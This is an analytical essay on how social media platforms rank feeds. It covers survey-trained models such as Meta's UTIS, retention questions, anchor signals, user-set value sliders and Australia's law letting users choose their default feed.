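In January 2026, Meta described a model trained on survey answers from users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed. Meta asks users in randomly selected viewing sessions, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", with answers from 1 to 5. It weights the answers to account for sampling and nonresponse, converts them to yes or no, and trains the User True Interest Survey (UTIS) model to predict them.

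UTIS is a small layer on top of the main ranking model. Its inputs include that model's predictions, such as the chance of a like or a share, and facts about the user and the video. In effect, the survey answers affect how much each predicted behaviour counts. If people who are likely to finish a certain video often say that it doesn't match their interests, UTIS can learn to discount watch time for videos of that kind. Meta adds the UTIS score to its value formula, where a high score modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it. Meta also uses UTIS in retrieval, so a niche video that the old system would have dropped is more likely to reach the ranker.

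Meta compared UTIS with its earlier rule for guessing people's interests:

| Measure | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all verdicts that were right | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that were real matches | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These percentages are consistent with each other if about 39% of the surveyed videos were real matches. For 1,000 videos, the approximate counts would then be:

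| Prediction and answer | Earlier rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, and the viewer agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, but the viewer disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Predicted no match, but the viewer said it was one | 215 | 133 |
| Predicted no match, and the viewer agreed | 416 | 456 |

The earlier rule predicted 369 matches and was right about 178 of them, a precision of 48%. Social Media Today reported this figure as a 48.3% "alignment with true user interests" that had since risen to more than 70%. That compares the old rule's precision with the new model's accuracy. It also suggests that the share of well-chosen Reels rose from about half to more than 70%, but both figures measure how well a program predicts survey answers.

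By these counts, the earlier rule was slightly less accurate than predicting "no match" for every video, which would have been right 607 times out of 1,000. UTIS is a real improvement, but more than a third of the matches it predicts are still wrong.

The feed changed less. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, UTIS increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and reduced low ones by 6.84%. If 39% of ratings were high to begin with and the 5.4% is a relative increase, the share of high ratings rose to about 41%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%.

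Higher ratings are good evidence that UTIS worked as intended, but they come from the same kind of survey that Meta trained it on. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that random assignment doesn't remove nonresponse bias when people can ignore the survey. If a new ranking annoyed some users so much that they stopped answering, the average rating would go up.

The question also asks about people's interests rather than whether they are glad to have watched something. Paul could truthfully answer that a new feud clip matches his interests "a great deal" and still regret watching it.

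### Asking people whether they will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another group at Meta, compared three survey questions in *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the social media research conference ICWSM 2026. They surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025, putting each question to a separate sample. The surveys could appear after any recommended video, including one the user had skipped, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's data.

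The researchers then tried to predict whether each person would return to watch videos the next day. Their basic model used 28 days of past activity, activity on the same day, the person's interactions with the video, and facts about the video and the user. They added the answers to one question at a time:

| Question | Answers | Accuracy of the next-day prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No survey | – | 78.0% |
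| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 78.2% |

Only the question about returning, called Retentive Relevance, made a statistically significant difference. It also raised accuracy from 73% to 76% for users with little history on the platform.

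Five points is a large gain from one question about one video, but some of it may reflect the person rather than the video. Someone who opens the app every day will probably say they are likely to return, whatever they have just seen, and will probably be right. The model's activity data should account for much of this, but people know things it doesn't contain, such as whether they are going on holiday tomorrow. Lee and colleagues' test of push notifications had a similar problem.

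For the live ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability $\hat p$ that a user would say they were likely to return for similar posts. They left out neutral answers, which had made the model worse. The prediction changes a video's score only if it is fairly confident:

$$\text{final score} = \text{base score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

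The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the boost and the penalty. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a guitar lesson with $\hat p = 0.8$ gains 0.1, one with 0.5 keeps its score, and one with 0.2 loses 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09. The researchers chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the predictions above it would be correct.

A 14-day A/B test found small effects, all of them statistically significant:

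| Outcome | Change, with 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030 ± 0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169 ± 0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188 ± 0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36 ± 0.11 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6 ± 1.3 |

The paper describes these figures both as percentage changes and as percentage-point differences. Sessions per user is not a percentage, so at least that figure is more likely to be a percentage change, which would mean about three extra sessions for every 10,000. The falls in reports and "not interested" feedback are larger, and more informative because they suggest people saw fewer videos they objected to.

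Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test do not establish longer-run value to users. They also note that their survey question covers one recommendation at a time, not the whole session. A user might want more of each clip they watch and still think they have watched too many.

### Is a promise to return a sign of value?

Bakhshi and colleagues judged the three questions by how well the answers predicted retention, and the question about returning predicted it best. A question that perfectly measured whether people were better off would have failed this test if its answers had not predicted what people did the next day.

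The difference matters most when how much people value a video doesn't match how likely they are to return. Paul might honestly say that a feud clip was barely worth his time and that he is very likely to come back for more. A ranker trained on the first answer would demote the clip, while one trained on the second would promote it. There is a hint of this pattern in the researchers' data. For learning and do-it-yourself videos, people's intention to return correlated more strongly with whether the videos were worth their time (0.69) than with whether they matched their interests (0.55). For subjects such as celebrities and fashion, it correlated more strongly with matching their interests (0.65) than with being worth their time (0.51).

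Answers to the "worth your time" question did not improve the prediction of whether people would return the next day. The question had the largest sample of the three, so a shortage of answers probably doesn't explain this. If time well spent reliably brought people back the next day, the answers should have helped at least a little, so next-day retention is a poor stand-in for what people say was worth their time. The answers may have failed to help because one video has little influence on whether someone returns the next day, or because people who feel they wasted their time take weeks to change what they do.

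Meta's two accounts of interest matching are also hard to reconcile. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers about interests did not significantly improve predictions of whether users would return. But Meta says that every use of UTIS, which predicts answers to the same question, improved retention.

Both findings could be true, because predicting a return is different from causing one. Paul's answer about one video is a poor guide to whether he will open the app tomorrow. But if the app used such answers to choose the next thousand videos he saw, it could become noticeably better and he might come back more often. Conversely, an answer can predict returns well but be of little use for increasing them, which would explain why Retentive Relevance improved prediction by five points but increased sessions in the feed by only three in 10,000. So even a company that cared only about retention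 should hesitate to choose a survey question by how well it predicts retention. Meta gives no retention figure for UTIS, so the two systems can't be compared directly.

A defender of retention could argue that a service can't help people who stop using it. If Paul's app offered only worthy lessons and he stopped opening it, he might end up on a gossip website, as in the model by Anwar and colleagues. But in Khambatta and colleagues' experiment, readers who got articles matched to their ideal preferences both felt better off and were more willing to use the service again.

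The defender's best evidence comes from long experiments. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including penalties for clickbait, for a random group of users. Cunningham and colleagues report that these users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active than everyone else after two years. When YouTube lowered the scores of "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but overtook that of a comparison group within three months. People seem to tire of junk, and this can show up in retention over a year or two even if two weeks of clicks don't reveal it.

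This supports long-run retention as a better proxy than short-run clicks, but it doesn't make retention the right goal. People also return out of habit, and some return to things they would rather use less. Suppose ranking A brings back 90 of 100 users, who each watch ten videos and find an average of four worth their time, while ranking B brings back 88, who find an average of 5.5 of their ten worthwhile. A company that maximises retention would pick A, even though A produces 360 worthwhile viewings and B produces 484. The company could address the defender's point by requiring retention to stay above some minimum, then picking whichever ranking people found most worthwhile. The "worth your time" answers would then be useful even though they don't predict tomorrow's visits.

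### Anchoring value to one trusted signal

A platform that can't survey enough people might look for one behaviour whose meaning it trusts and use it to interpret the others. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues tried this on Twitter's notifications, using three days of data on millions of users. They treated whether a user values a notification as a hidden yes-or-no variable $V$ that affects what the user does. Their trusted behaviour, or anchor, was pressing "See less often", which they assumed nobody does on a notification they value.

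A simplified version shows how the anchor works. Suppose people press the button on 10% of the notifications they don't value, whatever else they do with them. Let $A$ stand for pressing the button and $b$ for some other behaviour, such as replying. Then

$$P(\text{not valued} \mid b) = \frac{P(A \mid b)}{P(A \mid \text{not valued})}$$

If people press the button on 3% of the notifications whose videos they watch, 0.03/0.10 = 30% of those notifications were unwanted. If they press it on 1% of the notifications they reply to, only 10% were unwanted. Using this rarely pressed button as an anchor makes it possible to estimate the value of every other action without choosing the weights by hand.

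The estimate depends on the 10% being the same for every behaviour. People who reply in anger might seldom press the button, because they want to see what the other person says next. If users press it on only 2% of the notifications they reply to but don't value, the same 1% would mean that half of all the notifications they reply to are unwanted.

People often open a notification to find out what it is before pressing the button that asks for fewer like it. When the researchers' model ignored this, a click appeared to lower the probability that the user valued the notification from an assumed 50% to 32%. When the model allowed use of the button to depend on whether people had opened the notification, a click raised the probability to 65% and a reply raised it to 93%.

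That last figure is surprising given Epstein and colleagues' later finding that the posts people replied to on X hardly matched their values. The studies cover different things, since a notification usually concerns someone the user knows or follows. People can also value an argument with someone they disagree with. But the model had no direct link between replying and pressing the button, so it could not have detected people who reply in anger without pressing the button.

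Milli and colleagues relied on a strong assumption about older data to estimate how often people open notifications they value. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that people valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this method a rough heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained on clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value. If so, the model would wrongly treat some of those extra clicks as evidence of value.

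Kuaishou has tried to predict satisfaction without training on survey answers. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (Shao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that clicks, watch time and likes often rank the same videos differently. Its model gives each video a predicted satisfaction and a level of uncertainty, which is higher when these behaviours disagree. Training then concentrates on the videos with high uncertainty. The resulting ranking matched questionnaire answers better than earlier rankings did. But when a user clicks a video, watches it to the end and likes it, the model's uncertainty is low even if the user was not satisfied.

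An anchor is a signal that a platform trusts to show whether users value an item, so it is useful only if it deserves that trust. Milli and colleagues rejected Twitter's "favourite" button as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation. A platform could use survey answers instead, and surveying a random sample of users would avoid relying on the few who press "See less often". It would then have to assume that people who say a video was worth their time are right. Milli and colleagues suggest testing any such measure against other evidence, such as interviews about why people press a button, or whether more users complain or leave once the platform ranks content by that measure. They also argue that a platform that records little besides clicks cannot work out what its users value from that data, so it has to give them better ways to say what they value.

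## Letting users set the ranking themselves

A survey answer about one video helps a platform rank that video and others like it. A platform could instead let Paul choose the values, the topics or the kind of feed he wants, and rank everything accordingly. That choice is also a stated preference, but it covers thousands of posts at once, and Paul can make it before any of them tempts him. However, he has to predict what a setting will do to his feed, which is harder than judging a video he has just watched.

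### Ranking posts by weighted values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built a system that lets people re-rank their "For You" feed on X by the values that posts express. A language model, GPT-4o, first uses each post's text, images and links to score it on 19 basic values, from 0 to 6, where 6 means the post strongly expresses the value. The researchers checked these scores on 4,562 posts that at least four people had labelled. On average, the model's score was 0.95 points away from the average human label, while one person's label was 1.07 points away from the average of the others. The model's scores were therefore about as close to the average label as another person's would be, though one point is a large gap on a 0-to-6 scale.

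The user then moves a slider for each value to set a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). Sliders left at 0 have no effect. The score of post $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{19} w_k\,v_{ik}$$

where $w_k$ is the user's weight for value $k$ and $v_{ik}$ is the post's score on that value. The system sorts the posts from highest to lowest and leaves tied posts in X's original order.

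This is a weighted sum, like a platform's value formula, but the user chooses the weights, and they apply to what a post expresses rather than to what the user will probably do.

Suppose Paul's feed contains the sneering claim about self-taught guitarists and the photograph of a restored guitar. He wants more achievement and pleasure, and less power (influence and the right to command):

| Value | Paul's weight | Sneering claim | Guitar photograph |
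|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pleasure | 0.25 | 0 | 4 |
| Power | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| Total score | | 2 + 0 − 3 = −1 | 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 |

The photograph ranks first, no matter how likely Paul is to reply to the claim. If he had left the power slider at 0, both posts would score 2 and stay in X's order, which would have put the claim first under Twitter's 2023 weights.

A post scores 0 on a value whether it opposes that value or has nothing to do with it. A post mocking conservationists therefore gets the same score for the preservation of nature as a cake recipe, so Paul can't use that slider to rank the mockery lower.

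### Can people recognise the feed they asked for?

In March 2025, the researchers surveyed 141 Americans about their values. They then ranked posts from each person's X feed by one of that person's most important values, and showed them the top 20 beside the top 20 in X's order, without saying which was which. People identified the feed ranked by the value 76.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right about 90% of the time for caring, but only 47% for interpersonal conformity, which means avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

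In a second experiment that July, 250 people set the sliders themselves while watching their feed change. The researchers randomly varied how many sliders each person could move: one to five, or all 19. Each person then tried four times to pick out the feed ranked by their settings, with new posts each time. They succeeded 63.4% of the time overall. People who had moved one slider succeeded 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who had moved several. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

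If we assume that people either recognised their feed or guessed, they recognised it in about 45% of comparisons with one active value and 23% of those with several. This is a practical problem because users need to see what a setting has done before they can correct it.

The settings did change the feeds, though. For the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the new order had an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.06 with X's order, which means the two rankings agreed on which of two posts should come first about 53% of the time. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values people want to see. But a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero with X's order, so the figure shows only that the sliders changed the order a lot. Participants also never said which feed they would rather read, and they used the system for a single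 session.

Epstein and colleagues found that X's algorithm tended to amplify values that users ranked low, but they left open whether people want to see values they don't hold. The sliders provide evidence on this question. Among the 47 people who had all the sliders, the average correlation between a person's settings and their answers to the values questionnaire was 0.39. People mostly asked for values they held, but the match was loose. Some of the mismatch may be error, since setting 19 sliders is tiring and several participants complained of too many options.

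### Feeds that echo the user

A person who asks only for values they already hold may stop seeing any others. Ranking by survey answers carries a similar risk, but sliders can make it worse because a small movement can have a drastic effect. Suppose Paul is a little tired of posts about tradition and moves only that slider, to −0.25. Every post that expresses tradition then scores below 0, and every other post scores exactly 0. A setting of −1 would produce the same split. In the second experiment, the system chose 20 posts from about 210, so Paul would see no posts about tradition as long as at least 20 of those 210 didn't express it.

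Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user's feed can differ from other people's. If nine in ten users see at least two posts about tradition in every hundred, for example, a user might be able to reduce such posts to two in every hundred but not to zero. They also suggest "bridging" algorithms, which look for posts that express opposing values but that many different people appreciate.

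Both remedies overrule what Paul asked for, and a platform that uses them should be able to explain why. A better first step would be to make the slider do what it appears to do. The researchers note that the formula could include X's engagement score as one more term. A weight of −0.25 might then move posts about tradition down a few places instead of removing them, and Paul could still choose −1 if he wanted them gone.

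Filtering by values also allows a wider range of views than filtering by opinion. A supporter and an opponent of Paul's city-centre car ban may both write out of concern for other people, one for children with asthma and the other for disabled drivers. A user who turned up "caring" could see what both wrote.

### The controls that platforms offer

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" uses topics instead of values. It lists topics based on a person's activity in the app, and the person can edit the list. *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Instagram began testing the feature on Reels in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June.

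Threads, another Meta app, has tested letting users adjust their feeds in ordinary language. They write a post beginning "Dear algo" and say what they want more or less of. Leech (2026) explains in *How to train your algorithm* that the changes are temporary, and that other people can see the requests if the user's profile is public. Paul might not want his friends to read that he needs help to stop watching celebrity feuds.

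Topics are easier to understand than 19 abstract values, but they convey little about tone. If Paul asks for more guitar, the sneering claim about self-taught guitarists matches his request. The list of topics also starts from his past behaviour, so it may include gossip he regrets and omit lute-making, which the app has never shown him. He can easily remove the gossip, but he has to think of lute-making himself.

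How much these controls matter depends on how many people use them and how much weight the platform gives them. Hutchinson gives no figures for either, and says only that edits help the system revise its settings for each user, so predicted engagement could still outweigh a user's edits. Suppose gossip fills 30% of the average feed, and 5% of users remove it from their list. If gossip then falls to 24% of those users' feeds, they lose only a fifth of the gossip they asked to remove, and its share across the whole platform falls only to 29.7%.

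Instagram could measure how an edit changes people's feeds by delaying the edits of a randomly chosen group for a week or two and comparing what the groups saw. Comparing feeds before and after an edit would not isolate its effect, because someone who has just decided to give up gossip may also click on less of it.

In the X experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants had already chosen a simpler control, the chronological feed. People who join a paid study may be unusual, but a control that a quarter of users adopt is more than a token option.

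### Who prefers chronological order?

In 2026, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reported that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users of social media, however, 38% preferred chronological feeds and 44% preferred algorithmic ones.

Sky TG24's *Feed social* (2026) suggests that heavy users adapt to the algorithm and even learn to appreciate it. If so, this is the kind of changed preference that is hard to judge. But people may also become heavy users because the algorithm suits them, while those it annoys gradually leave. A single poll can't distinguish these explanations. Both could be true, since Gauthier and colleagues found that turning the algorithm on increased people's use of X.

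Preferences also differ by age. In an earlier YouGov poll, adults under 30 preferred algorithmic feeds to chronological ones by 51% to 30%, while older adults preferred chronological feeds by 57% to 16%. In March 2023, 38% of adults under 30 had preferred algorithmic feeds.

Asking people to choose between chronological and algorithmic display also hides support for having both. When YouGov asked about each separately, 76% of Americans thought chronological display was a good idea and 48% thought algorithmic display was, so at least 24% must have approved of both.

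Meta and other companies reply that people claim to prefer feeds without an algorithm but engage with them less (Hutchinson, 2026, *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*). The people polled could still be right about what they prefer, because visits also get shorter when a feed becomes easier to leave. Someone who wanted to spend less time scrolling would count shorter visits as a success.

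### Australia's choice of default

In September 2026, Australia's prime minister and communications minister announced a draft law in *My feed, My Way* (Albanese and Wells, 2026). Platforms would have to notify all users and let them choose a default feed of either personalised recommendations or posts from the friends and creators they follow. Some coverage, including Hutchinson's, described the new law as a move to chronological defaults, but the announcement did not mention chronological order. GeekRadar points out in *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) that the option to see followed accounts leaves the order of posts open.

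Parliament passed the law on 25 November, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue*. It takes effect after a year, and the detailed rules on feeds are still to come.

The European Union already requires platforms to let users switch off profiling, but regulators complained that companies had not made this simple enough, according to The Straits Times' *Australia targets social-media algorithms with new user-choice rules*. Australia's version should be harder for platforms to hide, because they must ask every user which feed they want and open on that feed from then on.

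Critics wanted the law to go further. Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law* notes that the Greens called for platforms to get explicit consent before showing anyone an algorithmic feed. Most of the experts in The Straits Times' *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* also thought the algorithm should be off unless people asked for it. One of them, software engineering professor Rashina Hoda, worried that inertia would keep many people from opting out.

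Inertia can make the default matter more than the options. Suppose only one person in ten who dislikes a default ever changes it, and YouGov's figures describe what people want. The table shows how many people in every hundred would get the feed they prefer:

| Rule | All Americans | Heaviest users |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic unless the user changes it | 31 | 48 |
| Chronological unless the user changes it | 49 | 42 |
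| Everyone has to choose | 72 | 82 |

The remaining people expressed no preference between the two. A chronological default suits more people, but an algorithmic one suits more of the heaviest users, who account for a disproportionate share of the hours. Making everyone choose does better than either default in both columns, so Australia's approach seems right to me. Its advantage would shrink if many people dismissed the notification without reading it, and the law's effect would then depend on which feed those people got.

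A lasting choice could also help with self-control. If Paul picks the feed of followed accounts at eight in the evening, it will still be there at eleven unless he changes it in the settings. PetaPixel's *Australia Plans New Law to Let Users Switch Off Social Media Algorithms* (2026) reports that the minister, Anika Wells, told ABC News that people could change their minds "over and over", so Paul can switch back. But even the small effort of opening the settings gives him a moment to consider whether he wants to.

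### What chronological order leaves out

A chronological feed has a bias of its own, towards accounts that post often. Suppose Paul follows 100 accounts. Five of them post 41 times a day and the other 95, mostly friends, post once. That makes 300 posts a day, of which he reads the latest 30. On average, about 20 of those come from the five busy accounts, and each friend's post has a 10% chance of reaching him. If every platform worked this way, users who wanted attention would have a reason to post even more.

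Chronological order also discards information about which posts people want. The loss would have been small on Twitter, where the users surveyed by Milli and colleagues only slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. It would be much larger on a video app where Paul follows almost nobody and relies on recommendations to find teachers he has never heard of.

These drawbacks come from two separate decisions, about which accounts supply the posts and how to order them. A platform could limit Paul's feed to accounts he follows and still rank the posts. If it ranked them by predicted replies, he would get the angriest posts from people he knows. Australia's rules will need to address this to give users a meaningful choice. But a platform can also rank posts without predicting behaviour. If the app showed only the newest post from each account, the five busy accounts would take five of Paul's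 30 places, and each friend's chance of reaching him would rise from 10% to about 26%.
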